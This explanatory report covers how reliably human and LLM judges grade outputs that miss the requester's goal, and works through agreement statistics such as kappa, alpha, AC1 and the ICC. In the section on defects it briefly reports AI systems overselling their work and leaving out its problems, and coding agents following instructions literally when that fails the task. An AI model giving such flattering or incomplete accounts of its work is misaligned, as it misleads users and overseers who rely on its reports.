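# How reliably human and AI judges grade outputs that follow the rules but miss the goal

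## The defects being graded and what it means to grade them reliably

Language models now write advice, reports and code faster than anyone can check the output, and developers depend on grades from people and other models to tell good output from bad. They use these grades to compare systems, decide what to release, and train new models to produce whatever scores well.

Many faults are easy to grade, such as a program failing its tests or a summary exceeding its word limit. Objective misfit is harder to grade, because the output breaks no stated rule but serves the requester's goal poorly ("objective" here means "goal", not "impartial"). This can happen because the output focuses on something other than what matters most for the goal (wrong focus), is too unspecific to act on or to prove wrong (vagueness), or expresses more certainty than its evidence supports (overconfidence).

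### One request and three poor answers

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an AI system to advise whether the clinic should adopt a new finger-prick test for heart failure, in plain English and under eighty words. The manager attaches the maker's leaflet. It covers handling and storage, and it reports one study of 80 hospital patients with heart failure, in which the test picked up nine cases in ten. An answer with the wrong focus might run:

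> The test needs a drop of blood and a reader the size of a phone. Cartridges keep for twelve months in a refrigerator. The reader needs weekly cleaning and a shelf out of direct sun. Nurses can learn the procedure in about an hour from the maker's video.

Every sentence is true and every sentence is about the test. None bears on whether a result would change what the clinic does for a patient. A vague answer might run:

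> This test could be a useful addition, depending on your circumstances. Weigh the benefits against the costs, think about how it would fit your patients and your workflow, and involve the relevant staff early. If the balance looks favourable, adoption may well be reasonable.

Replace "test" with "booking system" and the advice reads just as well. An overconfident answer, finally:

> Yes, adopt it. The test will find nine in ten of your patients with heart failure, early enough to treat them well, and it will cut your needless referrals.

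This answer addresses the right question and gives a clear conclusion. But the evidence is a single small study of people already in hospital, whose illness is often more severe and easier to detect than that of people walking into a clinic, and the leaflet has nothing on referrals. The answer may be right, but readers can't know that from the leaflet.

A checklist of prohibitions catches none of the three. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave crowdworkers a list of ten errors to look for: harm, bad grammar, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misreporting the request, and self-contradiction. The clinic answers pass all or nearly all of these checks. A strict annotator might mark the storage details as irrelevant, though they are on topic. The same annotator might consider marking the overconfident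 answer for factual error, but nobody has shown its prediction to be false, and its figure of nine in ten comes from the leaflet. The vague answer is the least likely to be marked for an error because it asserts almost nothing.

Prohibitions cover things an answer must not contain, but these answers fail because they lack the deciding consideration, a commitment, or confidence that matches the evidence. Someone could add a rule such as "claim no more than the evidence supports", but applying it takes the judgement that the checklist was supposed to replace. Hosking and colleagues dropped criteria they considered too subjective when they built their list.

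The problem also occurs outside invented clinics. For *BASIS* (2026), annotators read 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, following the user's instruction to the letter was not enough to meet the task's requirements. The agents still followed the instruction literally in about 47% of those 47 sessions. They asked for clarification but kept the user's mistaken framing in another 34%, and they noticed the gap and acted on it in only 19%. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) covers similar failures, in which an agent misses requirements that users expect but never state. For example, someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still need emergency contacts to get through. On overconfidence, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives one writer's experience, rather than a count, of AI systems overselling their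 work and leaving out its problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

### Judges, rubrics and scoring formats

A human judge may be a crowdworker, a specialist such as a physician, or the person who made the request. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as taking in the item, the criteria, a format, and sometimes a reference answer, and producing a score, ranking or label, often with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Both human and LLM judges usually work from a rubric, which sets out the criteria and score levels in writing.

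In single-output scoring, the judge rates one answer, perhaps from 1 to 5 or as a yes or no. In pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two answers and can sometimes declare a tie. Pairwise choice spares the judge from deciding what a 3 means, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good. A judge comparing the vague clinic answer with the one about refrigerators will pick a winner even though neither gives the manager any advice.

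Single-output scoring keeps the absolute level but needs scale anchors, which are descriptions or examples that define each level. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, uses a scale that comes unusually close to measuring objective misfit. It rates from 0 to 3 how well a response advanced the user's stated goal. An answer gets a 0 if it abandons the goal, for instance by switching to a tangential topic, a 1 if it names the goal but offers nothing to act on, a 2 if it gives useful advice but omits a critical component, and a 3 if it gives substantive advice that a reasonable person could act on. The vague clinic answer would get a 1, and the answer about storage a 0 or a 1. The overconfident answer could well get a 3, since the manager could act on it right away. An answer with one form of misfit can therefore score highly on a scale built around the requester's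 goal, even though the other two forms score low.

Judges can also grade a whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested LLM judges both ways. They treated separate grading as primary because of the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer influences every individual grade. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect in crowdworkers when they mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt.

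These choices vary even between studies that are meant to measure the same thing. In SummEval, a standard benchmark of summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three later papers that had LLM judges grade fluency on SummEval. The scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100, the judges saw summaries singly or in pairs, and one paper didn't define fluency. If the meaning of "fluency" varies this much between papers, the meaning of a looser notion such as "serves the goal" is unlikely to stay consistent without careful anchors.

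### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same output give the same result. It includes inter-rater agreement, which is agreement between different judges, and self-consistency, which is one judge's agreement with its own earlier grading. Validity is how far a grade reflects the quality that the judge is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take from measurement theory the rule that random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. In simple form:

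grade = true quality + shared error + individual error

If individual errors are independent, averaging the grades of *n* judges divides their variance by *n*. The shared error stays exactly where it was.

If five judges all give the overconfident clinic answer full marks because it is direct and sounds expert, they agree perfectly, but all five have missed the weakness of the study. People do share mistakes of this kind. Hosking and colleagues had models answer either authoritatively or hesitantly, then compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Judges can also give the same score for different reasons. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes explained identical scores differently, and they tended to credit dense answers with many references whether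 or not the references were good.

Models share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They examined the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident but disagreed with the human label. The LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. "Error" here means disagreement with a human label, and human labels are noisy. Even so, a second opinion from an LLM judge adds much less information than it appears to.

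Stability can mislead in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two quantities for a judge. Invariance, *S*, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged. Sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that alters that quality. They prove that neither constrains the other. For example, a judge who gives every answer a 4 has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and would get a perfect score on a test of consistency alone. They then tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, *S* was 0.945 but *R* was only 0.319, meaning that the judges kept their verdicts after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

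Judges can also disagree without either of them grading badly. Suppose the clinic's doctors settled the medical question last month, and the manager only wants to know whether the clinic can run the test. Then the answer about refrigerators and training is the best of the three. One judge reads "should we adopt it" as a medical question and gives that answer a 1, while another reads it as a practical question and gives it a 4. Each might give the same grade again a month later, but the average of their grades, 2.5, would be wrong under both readings.

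In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined cases from two datasets in which annotators had preferred different answers. In 20% of the sampled cases from one dataset and 22% from the other, each answer addressed a valid reading of an underspecified prompt. For example, in response to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database, and the other produced a database command line and waited for input.

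An evaluator can collect these readings instead of forcing a choice between them. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced choice, where a rater must select one option, from a response set, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. They used five commercial models to rate toxic comments. The judge chosen by the usual method, which scores judges against a single label per item, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

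Clearer requests may also help judges agree, to a limited extent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of medical chatbot replies. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the scenario lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, whereas genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. But unclear scenarios accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases and was not explained by any feature the researchers could identify.

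### The nearest criteria that researchers have measured

Most studies of judges were designed to measure qualities related to objective misfit, not objective misfit itself, so their results can serve only as proxies for it.

The closest measures of wrong focus are centrality and irrelevant material. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had experts grade critiques of philosophical and other arguments on several scales from 0 to 1. Centrality is how badly the argument would suffer if the claims under attack proved false. "Dead weight" is the share of the critique that contributes nothing to its case. According to their rubric, a poor critique can still earn full marks for correctness if it only picks at details, which is almost exactly wrong focus. Judges can assess a critique's centrality against the text it criticizes, but for advice they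 have only the requester's goal, which they may have to guess.

Vagueness has two proxies, clarity and specificity. Cooper and colleagues define clarity as how well a careful reader can pin down the meaning, so a dense but rigorous proof scores 1. Their rubric counts stock phrases about unexplained "nuanced complexities" as dead weight, so a single fault can fall under two headings. *SCORE* (2026) grades specificity as a separate criterion, and specificity scores varied more than scores on the other criteria. Graders also seem to find it hard to agree on specificity. In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), two of the researchers graded feedback to rock climbers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.28 for specificity and 0.60 for whether a climber could act on the feedback. These figures are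 weak evidence because they come from only 24 and 14 usable samples. Grading specificity would also miss some failures, such as the clinic answer about cartridges and sunlight, which is very specific.

The proxies for overconfidence are hedging and expressed certainty. HealthBench, the dataset behind the physician study, has a group of criteria on hedging, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 19.2% of those cases, the lowest rate among seven groups. Hosking and colleagues had annotators rate assertiveness from 1 to 5. But these ratings describe only how an answer sounds, and an assertive answer backed by strong evidence is not overconfident. Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring overconfidence because they compare a claim with its evidence. They separate a claim's scope (how many situations it covers) from its strength (how firmly it commits to each). The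 overconfident clinic answer overstates both, turning hospital patients into "your patients" and a result from one study into "will find". All seven of the LLM judges in Chen and colleagues' study were better at noticing overstated scope than overstated strength.

### Why there is no answer key

Checking judges against correct grades would be simpler but is rarely possible. The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Leike drew in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (November 2024), explains why. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria, so that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a theorem is crisp. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. People recognise a picture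 of a bus at once, for example, though they find it hard to specify what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are troublesome when human judgement is also systematically flawed.

The post *benchmarking real work* describes two sources of fuzziness. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to tell whether it has been met. The clinic request has both. The manager could remove the first by explaining what "should" means. The second would remain, because the clinic would have to use the test for years to learn whether adopting it was wise, and even then nobody would know how the same patients would have fared without it.

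Without an answer key, researchers mostly compare a judge's grades with other people's grades: a panel's majority vote, an average, or the view of someone they trust more than the judge. "Accuracy" in these studies means agreement with those people, including any errors they share. Researchers can instead insert a fault into an output deliberately, so they know what a judge should find. This works only for faults they can think of and insert cleanly, and deleting a hedge is much easier than making an answer miss the point.

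## How agreement between judges is calculated

The simplest way to compare two judges is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which they give the same grade. It can be high even when the judges share no standard. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a study in which pairs of doctors agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases when judging whether past caesarean sections had been appropriate. If each doctor had called 80% of the operations appropriate, chosen at random, a pair would still have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

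Most agreement coefficients therefore take the agreement expected by chance out of the observed agreement:

coefficient = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all have this form, but they estimate *E* differently, and their estimates are very far apart when defects are rare.

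### A worked example

Suppose two judges, Ruth and Omar, each screen the same 100 answers for vagueness.

| | Omar flags | Omar passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ruth passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on the 5 answers that both flag and the 85 that both pass, so *P* = 0.90.

**Cohen's kappa.** Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Its chance term is the agreement that two judges would reach if each kept their own rate of flagging but chose answers independently. Ruth and Omar each flag 10%, so by chance they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the answers and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That makes *E* = 0.82, and

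kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

In other words, chance left 18 percentage points of agreement still to gain, and the judges gained 8 of them.

**Krippendorff's alpha.** Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The chance disagreement is the probability that two grades differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 grades (20 flags and 180 passes). This is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. Ruth and Omar disagree on 10% of the answers, so alpha = 1 − 0.10 / 0.181 = 0.45. Alpha differs slightly from kappa because the grades are drawn without replacement, and the difference would disappear in a large sample.

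**Gwet's AC1.** Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, reasons that judges guess only when they are unsure, so only some of their grades can agree by luck. If at least one judge guesses between two options, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of answers flagged. This quantity is 1 when judges flag half the answers and close to 0 when they flag almost none or almost all. Multiplying by one half gives *E* = 2*q*(1 − *q*). For Ruth and Omar, *q* = 0.10 and *E* = 0.18, so

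AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88

The same 200 grades therefore give 0.44, 0.45 or 0.88.

### Why rare defects pull the coefficients apart

Now suppose Ruth and Omar screen 100 answers from a much vaguer system. They again disagree on ten, but this time both flag 45 and both pass 45.

| | Vagueness is rare | Vagueness is common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 5 | 45 |
| Only Ruth flags | 5 | 5 |
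| Only Omar flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 85 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Kappa changes because judges agree by chance much more often when both pass nearly everything. If two judges each flagged ten of the 100 answers at random, they would disagree on 18 on average, and Ruth and Omar's ten disagreements are more than half of that. If each flagged 50 at random, they would disagree on 50 on average, and ten is a fifth of that.

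The effect can be extreme. In an example of Gwet's, two raters classify 125 people, both choosing "positive" for 118 and disagreeing on the other 7. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Cicchetti and Feinstein described such results in 1990 as paradoxes of kappa. They also occur in practice. In *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, coders used a form to classify stories of recovery, then used it again later. Narrators rarely had a visual difficulty, and the two codings agreed on this item 98.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.00. If neither judge ever flags anything, *E* equals 1 and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero.

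Kappa is also less precise when the defect is rare, because it then depends heavily on a few answers. The standard variance formula for two judges gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.73 around the kappa of 0.44, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced sample. A sample of 100 answers is therefore too small to estimate kappa well when the defect is rare.

### Whether kappa or AC1 is misleading

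Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every grade as a possible guess. If Ruth and Omar are competent, most of the 85 answers they both passed were plainly not vague, so it seems wrong to attribute that agreement to luck. Gwet simulated raters who guessed on a fixed share of cases and graded the rest correctly, with 95% of cases in one category. When each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

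Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 adjusts for rarity in the wrong direction. The quantity 2*q*(1 − *q*) is how often two independent judges with the same flagging rate would disagree. It shrinks as a defect becomes rarer, so AC1 rises for a given percent agreement, even though that agreement has become easier to reach by chance. If Ruth and Omar each flagged 10 of 100 answers at random, they would agree on about 82. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.78.

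Vach and Gerke also work through the worst case. In the vagueness example, this would mean that Ruth and Omar each flag ten answers but never the same one, so they agree only on the 80 that neither flagged. Kappa is then −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. So when each judge flags a tenth of the answers, AC1 can only fall between 0.76 and 1, and the earlier 0.88, which seemed high, is halfway along that range. Vach and Gerke criticize Gwet's simulations too, because they measured bias against a "true" reliability defined by the same model of guessing that AC1 came from, so AC1 was likely to do best.

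An experiment with real people partly answers that last criticism. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right and could estimate how much agreement came from lucky guesses. They grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. Where 99% of items fell into one category, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Across all sessions, percent agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of the variation, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa.

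This is good evidence that people guess less than kappa's chance term implies. It is weaker evidence about how well they find rare defects, which is what matters to someone screening answers for vagueness. A session of 100 pairs at 99 to 1 has about one item on the rare side, so the result depends almost entirely on the common side.

A more useful figure for that purpose is positive agreement, which is agreement on the flagged answers alone:

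positive agreement = 2 × answers both flag / (Ruth's flags + Omar's flags) = 10 / 20 = 0.50

When one judge flags an answer as vague, the other does so only half the time. When one passes an answer, the other does so 94% of the time (170 / 180). Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting these two figures separately. In the balanced sample, both are 0.90. AC1 alone doesn't show the weak agreement on vague answers, so it is riskier than kappa for this job. Kappa reflects the weak agreement, but an estimate from 100 answers is too imprecise to be much use. If an evaluator publishes the four counts in the table, readers can calculate all of these figures themselves.

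The choice of agreement statistic matters much less when grades are evenly split. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) compared two LLM judges on 1,772 yes-or-no decisions about medical answers. They agreed on 89.8%, with a kappa of 0.79 and an AC1 of 0.80, almost the same as in the balanced example. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests choosing cases to get this balance. An evaluator could do so by adding answers already suspected of vagueness, but kappa would then describe the enriched sample, not the system's everyday output.

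### The customary cut-offs

Researchers often interpret an agreement coefficient using the bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide. Altman later kept most of the boundaries but renamed some of the bands, calling the top one "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prefers Altman's wording because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, and warns that neither version helps much in understanding what a value means clinically.

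The other familiar pair of thresholds comes from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.800. These thresholds are stricter, but they are also conventions. Krippendorff said the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, which varies by use. A grade that decides which of two drafts a person reads first can be much less reliable than one that decides whether to release a system.

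By these labels, Ruth and Omar's agreement is "moderate" when vagueness is rare and "substantial" when it is common, even though they disagree ten times in each sample. Their alpha is 0.45 in the first sample, far below Krippendorff's lower threshold, and 0.801 in the second, just above his upper one. Applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1 would raise the first sample's label to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to this practice because the bands were made for kappa, and AC1 is usually higher. AC1 has no established bands of its own, so *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in milk teeth, reports kappa alongside it.

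### More judges, ordered scores and missing grades

Fleiss extended Scott's pi to larger panels in a measure usually called Fleiss' kappa. Each answer's score is the number of pairs of judges who agree divided by the number of possible pairs. If three of four judges flag an answer, 3 of the 6 pairs agree, so the score is 0.5. *P* is the average score over all answers, and *E* is the sum of the squares of each category's overall share of grades. If 10% of the panel's grades are flags, *E* = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, just as for Ruth and Omar, so Fleiss' kappa has the same problem with rare defects. It also requires the same number of grades for every answer. AC1 extends to larger panels too, with the same *P* and a chance term that generalizes the one above.

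Kappa in its basic form counts every disagreement equally. That makes sense for a flag but not for a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 against 3 is a quibble and 0 against 3 is a serious dispute. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

A common penalty in weighted kappa is the squared difference between the two scores, which is 1 for scores of 2 and 3, and 9 for scores of 0 and 3. Suppose two judges score the same 100 answers from 0 to 3, each judge uses each score 25 times, and they agree on 60 answers. Ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47, however far apart they are on the other 40. The average penalty expected by chance is 2.5. If all 40 disagreements are by one point, the average observed penalty is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 2.5 = 0.84. If all 40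 are between 0 and 3, the average observed penalty is 3.6 and weighted kappa is −0.44. A report of weighted kappa should state which penalty it used, because the choice can change the result this much.

Krippendorff's alpha covers all these cases with one formula. It takes any number of judges, and the researcher chooses a measure of distance between grades that suits the type of grade. For plain categories, two grades either match or they don't. For ordered scores, the distance depends on how many of the grades fall between the two ranks. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. Krippendorff's example has four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 possible grades missing. The same grades give an alpha of 0.743 if treated as categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numbers. Alpha is higher for ranks and numbers because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values,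 which count for less under those two distances.

Alpha uses whatever pairs of grades exist for each item. In the example, alpha leaves out one item because it has only one grade. Alpha is convenient for large projects in which each judge sees only some of the outputs. But if judges skip the answers they find hardest, alpha measures agreement on the easier ones.

### The judge who always scores a point higher

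For numerical scores the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, define it as the correlation between one rating of a target and another rating of the same target. It begins by dividing each score into parts:

score = overall average + output effect + judge effect + residual

The output effect is how far an answer is above or below the average. The judge effect is how generous or severe a judge is on the whole, and the residual is everything else. In simplified form, the two main versions of the ICC are:

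consistency = output variance / (output variance + residual variance)

absolute agreement = output variance / (output variance + judge variance + residual variance)

Suppose Ruth gives four answers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Omar gives the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Omar's score is always one point higher, so the residual variance is zero and consistency is a perfect 1. The output variance is 1.67. The judges' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, which gives a judge variance of 0.5. Absolute agreement is therefore 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77.

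Now suppose the answers are more alike. Ruth gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, and Omar gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. Omar is still one point more generous, but the output variance falls to 0.33 and absolute agreement falls to 0.33 / 0.83 = 0.40. The ICC depends on how varied the outputs are as well as on the judges, much as kappa depends on how common a defect is. The same judges will therefore look more reliable on a benchmark of very good and very bad answers than on answers from closely matched systems.

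Whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of selecting faces. Consistency is enough if researchers take the few faces with the highest average ratings, because a generous rater does little harm. They need absolute agreement if they take every face above a set score. Similarly, a developer who releases only systems that average 3.5 or more needs absolute agreement, because Omar will pass some systems that Ruth would fail. Absolute agreement also matters if Ruth grades one system and Omar grades another, because Omar's extra point would make the system he grades look better.

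Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all the single-score versions. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some judges are systematically more generous than others. Authors also need to name the version they used. Shrout and Fleiss, who listed six versions, complained in 1979 that researchers often failed to do so. The more recent *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten.

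The following choices suit most grading studies.

| Grades | Suitable coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Yes/no flags, two judges | Cohen's kappa, with positive agreement and the four counts if the defect is rare |
| Yes/no flags or categories, the same number of judges for every output | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered scores, two judges | Weighted kappa |
| Ordered scores, many judges | Krippendorff's alpha with the distance for ranks |
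| Numerical scores, every judge grades every output | ICC for consistency or absolute agreement, depending on use |
| Any of these with missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha with the matching distance |

### Where the variation in scores comes from

A single coefficient shows how much noise there is but not where it comes from. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with this by estimating each part of the score variance separately. The simplest design has the same three parts as the ICC: output, judge and residual. A first study, the "G study", estimates these parts. Researchers then use the estimates to plan the grading they care about, the "decision study".

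Shrout and Fleiss give an example in which four judges rate six targets. From their figures, the variance between targets is about 2.6, the variance between judges 5.2, and the residual 1.0. So the targets account for only 29% of the variation in scores, and differences in severity between judges account for 59%. The ICC is 0.29 for absolute agreement and 0.71 for consistency. The two values differ so much because the judges largely agree on which targets deserve higher scores but use very different parts of the scale.

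If most of the unwanted variance comes from severity, an evaluator can train judges on shared examples, adjust for each judge's average, or have the same people grade every system under comparison. These steps don't help much if the residual is the main problem. The residual combines judges' particular views of individual answers, as when two judges read the clinic manager's question differently, with momentary inconsistency, as when a judge is tired. Separating the two requires each judge to grade the same answers more than once. Larger designs can also estimate how much variance comes from the occasion or the wording of the rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas applied a similar breakdown to physicians' disagreements in HealthBench.

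### What averaging several judges gains

If one judge is too noisy, an evaluator can average several. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the gain in 1910, and it follows in a few steps from the variance parts. Let *T* be the variance due to real differences between outputs and *N* the variance due to one judge's errors. The reliability of a single judge is

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *N*)

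Averaging *m* judges with independent errors divides *N* by *m* and leaves *T* alone. The reliability of the average is therefore *T* / (*T* + *N*/*m*). Multiplying top and bottom by *m* and dividing both by *T* + *N* gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = *m* × *r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If one judge has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three judges' scores has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of six has 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take fourteen judges, because each extra judge adds less than the one before. The formula also fits the example from Shrout and Fleiss, where averaging four judges raises absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.62 and consistency from 0.71 to 0.91.

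The formula's weak point is its assumption that judges' errors are independent. Suppose the variance of one judge's grades is 10, of which 2.5 reflects real quality, 1.5 reflects a bias that all the judges share, and 6 is individual error. Quality and shared bias both raise agreement, so single-judge reliability is (2.5 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.40. Averaging six judges' grades cuts the individual error variance to 1, and measured reliability rises to 4 / 5 = 0.80, as the formula predicts. But only 2.5 / 5, or half, of the variance in the averaged grades reflects real quality. Adding more judges could never raise that share above 2.5 / 4, or about 63%, even as measured reliability approached 1.

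## Expert panels rating arguments and research proposals

Averaging judges' scores removes individual errors but leaves shared ones, so it matters how much of the disagreement between good judges is carelessness and how much is a real difference in standards. Two studies help separate these by having experts grade alone, discuss their differences and then grade again. Cooper and colleagues graded critiques of arguments, and most of their scores ended up close together. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers graded research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

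### Grading critiques instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues' dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), covers questions that nobody can settle by looking up the answer, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. They assume that people who disagree about such a conclusion can still agree on how good a particular argument is. Each item pairs a position, which is a short text making a case, with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

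| Dimension | What the score measures |
| --- | --- |
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down the meaning |
| Dead weight | The share of the critique that contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
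| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The rater starts the overall score at strength multiplied by centrality, then adjusts it for insight, errors and padding. For example, a critique that completely refutes a quarter of the case starts at 0.25.

The first version of the dataset, from September 2025, contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, ethics, decision theory and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied the 1,458 ratings, but 946 of these came from one person, Emery Cooper. Rating a short item took 5 to 15 minutes. Raters could not see each other's first scores or who had written a critique, although the style often showed which ones models had written.

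### The test on 52 critiques

To measure agreement, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, while a fifth scored the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They agreed to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself, never just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues compared ratings by a weighted distance:

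distance = 0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

Identical ratings have a distance of 0. If the human rater found a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity scores count, because the other scores mean little when nobody can tell what the critique claims.

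| Ratings | Average distance from the panel's final average |
| --- | --- |
| Human raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Human raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 |

The comparison makes the human raters look somewhat better than they are, because each rater's own final scores are part of the average. If the four raters' errors were independent and equally large, a panel member would be a little over a fifth closer to the average than an equally good outsider. This effect is far too small to explain why GPT-5 is more than twice as far from the average as any rater was after discussion.

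It is harder to know what the discussion achieved, because all the raters took part and could have moved closer together by persuading each other of the same mistakes. But one result suggests that much of the early disagreement came from carelessness. Before seeing the other raters' scores, Emery Cooper rechecked most of the 52 ratings, and their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper also had ratings from LLM judges, but felt that they had helped little compared with the second look.

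The large disagreements that remained after the first round came mostly from raters reading the position or the critique differently, or disagreeing about how much detail a refutation needs, though some were substantive. Large gaps in correctness ratings were usually easy to close, because a rater had misjudged by eye what share of the claims was true.

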